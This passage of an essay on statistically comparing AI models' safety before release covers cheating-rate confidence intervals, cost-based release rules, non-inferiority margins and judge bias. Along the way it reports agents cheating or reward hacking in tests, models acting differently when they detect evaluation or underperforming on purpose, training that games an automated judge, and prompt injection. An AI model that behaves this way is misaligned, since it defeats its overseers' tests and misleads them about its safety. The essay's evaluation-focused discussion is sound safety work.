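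Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios came from 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. If that is a 95% interval, it is about as wide as one from 140 independent runs.

The table uses this figure to estimate z for five of the gaps. A z above 1.96 counts as significant. The last column is more conservative because it counts each scenario as one piece of evidence, which would be right if each model either always or never cheated in a given scenario.

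| Models compared | Gap (points) | z with 140 independent runs | z with 25 independent scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra and Fable | 3.3 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Fable and Neon | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Astra and Neon | 7.2 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11.9 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Neon and Grok | 42.9 | 8.9 | 3.8 |

Only the gap between Neon and Grok is clear on both assumptions. Astra probably cheats less than Neon, but the order of Astra and Fable is uncertain, and so is the order of the two models at the bottom. These estimates are rough because they don't account for the pairing of scenarios across models or any overlap between scenarios from the same environment. Gray Swan publishes results for each environment, so a buyer could compare two models in each one.

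The gap between Neon and Grok is also too wide for grading errors to explain easily. If the grader caught the same share of cheating by each model, its false positive rate would have to be at least 43 percentage points higher for Grok than for Neon to produce this gap. The gap between Astra and Neon would require a difference of about seven points.

Other research on cheating suggests that some error is likely. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that a language model was highly effective at detecting unambiguous cheating on programming tasks, but this finding does not cover ambiguous cases. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats the cheating rates from its automated monitor as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cheating. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* also reports that simple changes to the prompt considerably affected how much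 models cheated.

A low cheating rate is also weak evidence about other risks. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest in Gray Swan's test of indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. A company whose agents read email from strangers might reasonably choose a model with a higher cheating rate if it resists these attacks better.

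### A rule based on costs

A gap that is too small for one decision may be large enough for another, depending on the cost of a mistake. Let p be the probability that the new model is no worse than the old one, B the benefit of releasing it if that is true, and C the cost of releasing it if it is worse. If holding the model back counts as zero, the expected value of release is

pB − (1 − p)C

This is positive when

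p > C ÷ (B + C)

If releasing a worse model would do nine times as much harm as releasing a better one would do good, the developer needs to be more than 90% sure that the new model is better. The table converts several ratios of harm to benefit into score gaps, using the invented agreement curve from earlier, which reached 72% at a two-point gap and levelled off at 95%.

| C as a multiple of B | Probability needed | Score gap needed (points) |
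|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | any lead |
| 4 | 80% | 3.3 |
| 9 | 90% | 6.6 |
| 19 | 95% | no gap is enough |

By this rule, a two-point lead justifies release only if C is less than about 2.6 times B. The last row follows from the curve's ceiling, since people disagree with the judge on one pair in 20 no matter how wide the gap is. When a mistake would be very serious, the judge's scores alone therefore cannot justify a release.

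The conversion from gaps to probabilities assumes that people's verdict is right and that the new pair of models resembles those in the table. Other evidence should change the probability. Suppose good scores suggest a 95% chance that an update is no worse. Testers sense a problem with 60% of worse updates and with 15% of the others. If they sense one now, the probability falls to

(0.95 × 0.15) ÷ (0.95 × 0.15 + 0.05 × 0.60) = 83%

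If C is nine times B, the developer should no longer release the update after the testers' warning, even though most of their warnings are false alarms. OpenAI could have reasoned this way in April 2025, although it would have had to guess the numbers.

The developer can also collect more evidence. If p is 72% and C is nine times B, releasing immediately has an expected value of −1.8B, so it is better to wait. If the developer could learn for certain which model was safer, it would release the new one 72% of the time and gain B each time, so perfect information would be worth 0.72B. Human labels are imperfect and so are worth less, but collecting them can still make sense if the labelling and the delay cost much less than that.

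B and C are hard to estimate, and the developer has an incentive to bias the estimates. It receives much of the benefit of a release, while users and others bear much of the harm. If it counts only its own losses, C will be too low and the rule will allow too many releases. The harm also depends on how much worse the new model is, so C should be the average harm over all the ways the model could be worse, including unlikely disasters. Writing down the ratio before the test makes it harder for the developer to adjust it to suit the result.

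### Allowing a small margin

Many new models are meant to be more capable than their predecessors, not safer. The developer then needs to show only that safety has not become noticeably worse. Medical researchers use a non-inferiority test for the same problem, which arises when a new drug is cheaper or easier to take than an old one.

Before the test, the developer chooses a margin M, the largest increase in harm rate over the old model that it would accept. The new model passes if the upper end of the confidence interval for the increase is below M. Equivalence testing also limits how much the harm rate can fall, but a developer has no reason to reject a model for being much safer.

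Suppose both models score 4% and the margin is one point. With 500 prompts per model, the interval for the difference in scores runs from −2.4 to +2.4 points, so the new model fails despite its identical score. With 5,000, the interval runs from −0.8 to +0.8, and the model passes. If the models really are equally safe, the developer needs about 6,000 prompts per model for an 80% chance of passing. A margin of half a point raises that to about 24,000.

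A poor judge makes a non-inferiority test easier to pass. A judge that flagged answers at random would give any two models the same score on average, so with enough prompts every new model would pass. If a judge shrinks true gaps by a fifth, a one-point margin in human verdicts corresponds to 0.8 points on the automated score. If the judge's false positive rate differs between the models, no adjustment to the margin is safe, and the developer needs human labels for both models' answers. The developer should also confirm that the test can detect a difference, for instance by including a model that people already know to be less safe.

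Small allowances can add up over many releases. If each model is allowed to be one point worse than the last, ten releases could raise the rate of harm by ten points without any of them failing. Medical researchers call this "biocreep". A developer can prevent it by comparing each new model with a fixed reference model as well as with its predecessor.

### Rare harms behind a good average

A model's average score can improve while it becomes more dangerous in one area. The review *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* reports that the model avoided facilitating harm on 97.98% of single harmful requests through Anthropic's developer interface and 99.17% in Anthropic's app. The model also did better than Claude Opus 4.7 in longer conversations where a simulated adversary pushed towards harm.

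However, Anthropic found regressions in mental health tests. Opus 4.8 quite often suggested replacing one method of self-harm with a supposedly safer one. It also gave unconditional assurances that crisis lines were confidential. An overall rate near 98% would not have revealed either problem.

Weighting answers by severity is a partial remedy. Suppose the old model gives 60 mildly harmful answers in 10,000, and the new one gives 40 mildly harmful answers and one that could help someone kill. The new model has the lower rate of harmful answers, 0.41% against 0.60%. If the severe answer counts as much as 100 mild ones, the totals are 60 for the old model and 140 for the new one. But one severe answer is weak evidence about how often such answers occur, and the result depends heavily on the chosen weight.

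For the worst harms, a developer should set a separate limit that good results elsewhere can't offset. Checking such limits requires very large tests. To be 95% confident that a model gives a certain kind of answer less than once in 10,000 answers, the developer needs about 30,000 answers with no such case. Skilled testers can find failures more efficiently by attacking the model, but this doesn't show how common the failures are.

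Setting a separate limit for each category also causes false alarms, because every added comparison is another chance for a model to look worse by luck. With 12 independent categories, blocking any model that is significantly worse in at least one would stop about 26% of models that are exactly as safe as their predecessors. When a model scores worse in one category, it is better to have people read both models' answers, and to collect more answers if doubt remains. If the possible harm is severe, the model should not be released until this review is finished.

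### Safer than the last model, but safe enough?

None of these comparisons shows that either model is safe. Grok 4.7's cheating rate in Gray Swan's test was 12 points lower than Gemini 3.8 Flash's, but Grok still cheated in half of its runs. A developer that replaced a model like Flash with one like Grok could truthfully announce that improvement and still be releasing a model that often cheats.

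A model with a lower rate of harmful answers can also do more harm in total. If the old model receives a million dangerous requests and gives harmful help with 6% of them, it produces 60,000 harmful answers. If the new model is more popular and receives two million such requests, a rate of 4% produces 80,000. Each harmful answer from a more capable model can also be worse, since correct instructions for making a weapon are more dangerous than muddled ones.

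A release decision needs an absolute limit as well as a comparison. MLCommons uses both in its AILuminate benchmark. Most grades depend on how a model compares with a reference system, but the top grade, "Excellent", requires that fewer than 0.1% of the model's answers be unsafe, regardless of the reference system's results.

Developers use absolute limits for the most serious risks. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) assesses whether the company's models have reached "High" or "Critical" capability in biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) compares the model with critical capability levels. A model that reaches such a level needs stronger safeguards even if it refuses more harmful requests than its predecessor did.

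A judge's bias matters more under an absolute limit than in a comparison between two models, because errors that the models share no longer cancel out. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of safe responses, a 1% limit on the raw score would block every model, so the developer has to correct the score with human labels before applying the limit.

A model that is safer but not safe enough should sometimes still replace the old one. If the model already in use has a 6% rate of harm, keeping it because the new one's 4% rate is still above the absolute limit would leave users worse off. The absolute limit should then determine whether either model stays available, and with what restrictions.

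### When people agree with the score and are wrong

Even if a developer's agreement table shows that people would almost certainly choose the model with the better score, the people and the score could both be wrong. People may fail to notice that a chemical procedure works, or that an agent has cheated without leaving obvious traces. Efroni (2026) points out in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that both human inspection and language model judges can be unreliable at detecting cheating. The benchmark avoids relying on either by planting loopholes in its tasks, so that a program can detect when an agent exploits one.

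Where such a check exists, it is better evidence than either the judge or the raters. A developer can often test whether an agent deleted a file, leaked a password or altered a test. Most harmful text cannot be checked this way. It takes judgement to decide whether an answer encourages self-harm or makes a delusion worse, so the developer still needs people, preferably experts applying a written policy.

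Agreement with human raters shows whether an automated score can replace the human verdict that the developer would otherwise have asked for, but not whether that verdict predicts harm in the world. To find that out, the developer has to compare the raters' predictions with what happens after release, using user reports and investigations of serious incidents. For example, users in the trial of the GPT-4o update liked it, and the problem became clear only after wider use.

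NIST, the US standards agency, is similarly cautious about its automated counts of cheating. Its staff confirmed every reported case by reading the record of the run, but they still describe the figures as what their current tool detected, not as absolute claims about any model.

### When developers train towards the score

A score becomes less informative once developers use it to train or choose models. Translation researchers saw this when teams optimised their systems for popular metrics. It can happen even if no model is trained on the test. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a model, all with a true harm rate of 4%, and scores each on a separate set of 1,000 prompts. The version with the best score will look about 1.2 percentage points safer than it is, purely by chance.

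Testing the chosen version again on fresh prompts removes that illusion. It does not help if training has led the model to exploit the judge's errors, for example by adding an apology that the judge misclassifies as a refusal, because the gap would appear on new prompts too. In that case, the developer needs a judge that played no part in training and a new sample of human labels.

Outside evaluators can make this kind of optimisation harder. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data. Privacy helps less when a model detects that it is being tested and behaves better as a result. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 4 Argon covers this problem in its assessment of chemical, biological and nuclear risks, under evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance.

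A developer can check whether an automated score still tracks human judgment by having people label a few hundred answers from each major release and comparing the two results over time. If the automated score keeps improving while the human one stays level, training is probably raising the judge's scores without making the model safer. The developer should then stop using that judge in release decisions and rebuild any agreement table based on it. A few hundred labels won't reveal the divergence for rare harms, so for those the developer should concentrate the labels on the kinds of answer where the automated score has improved most.
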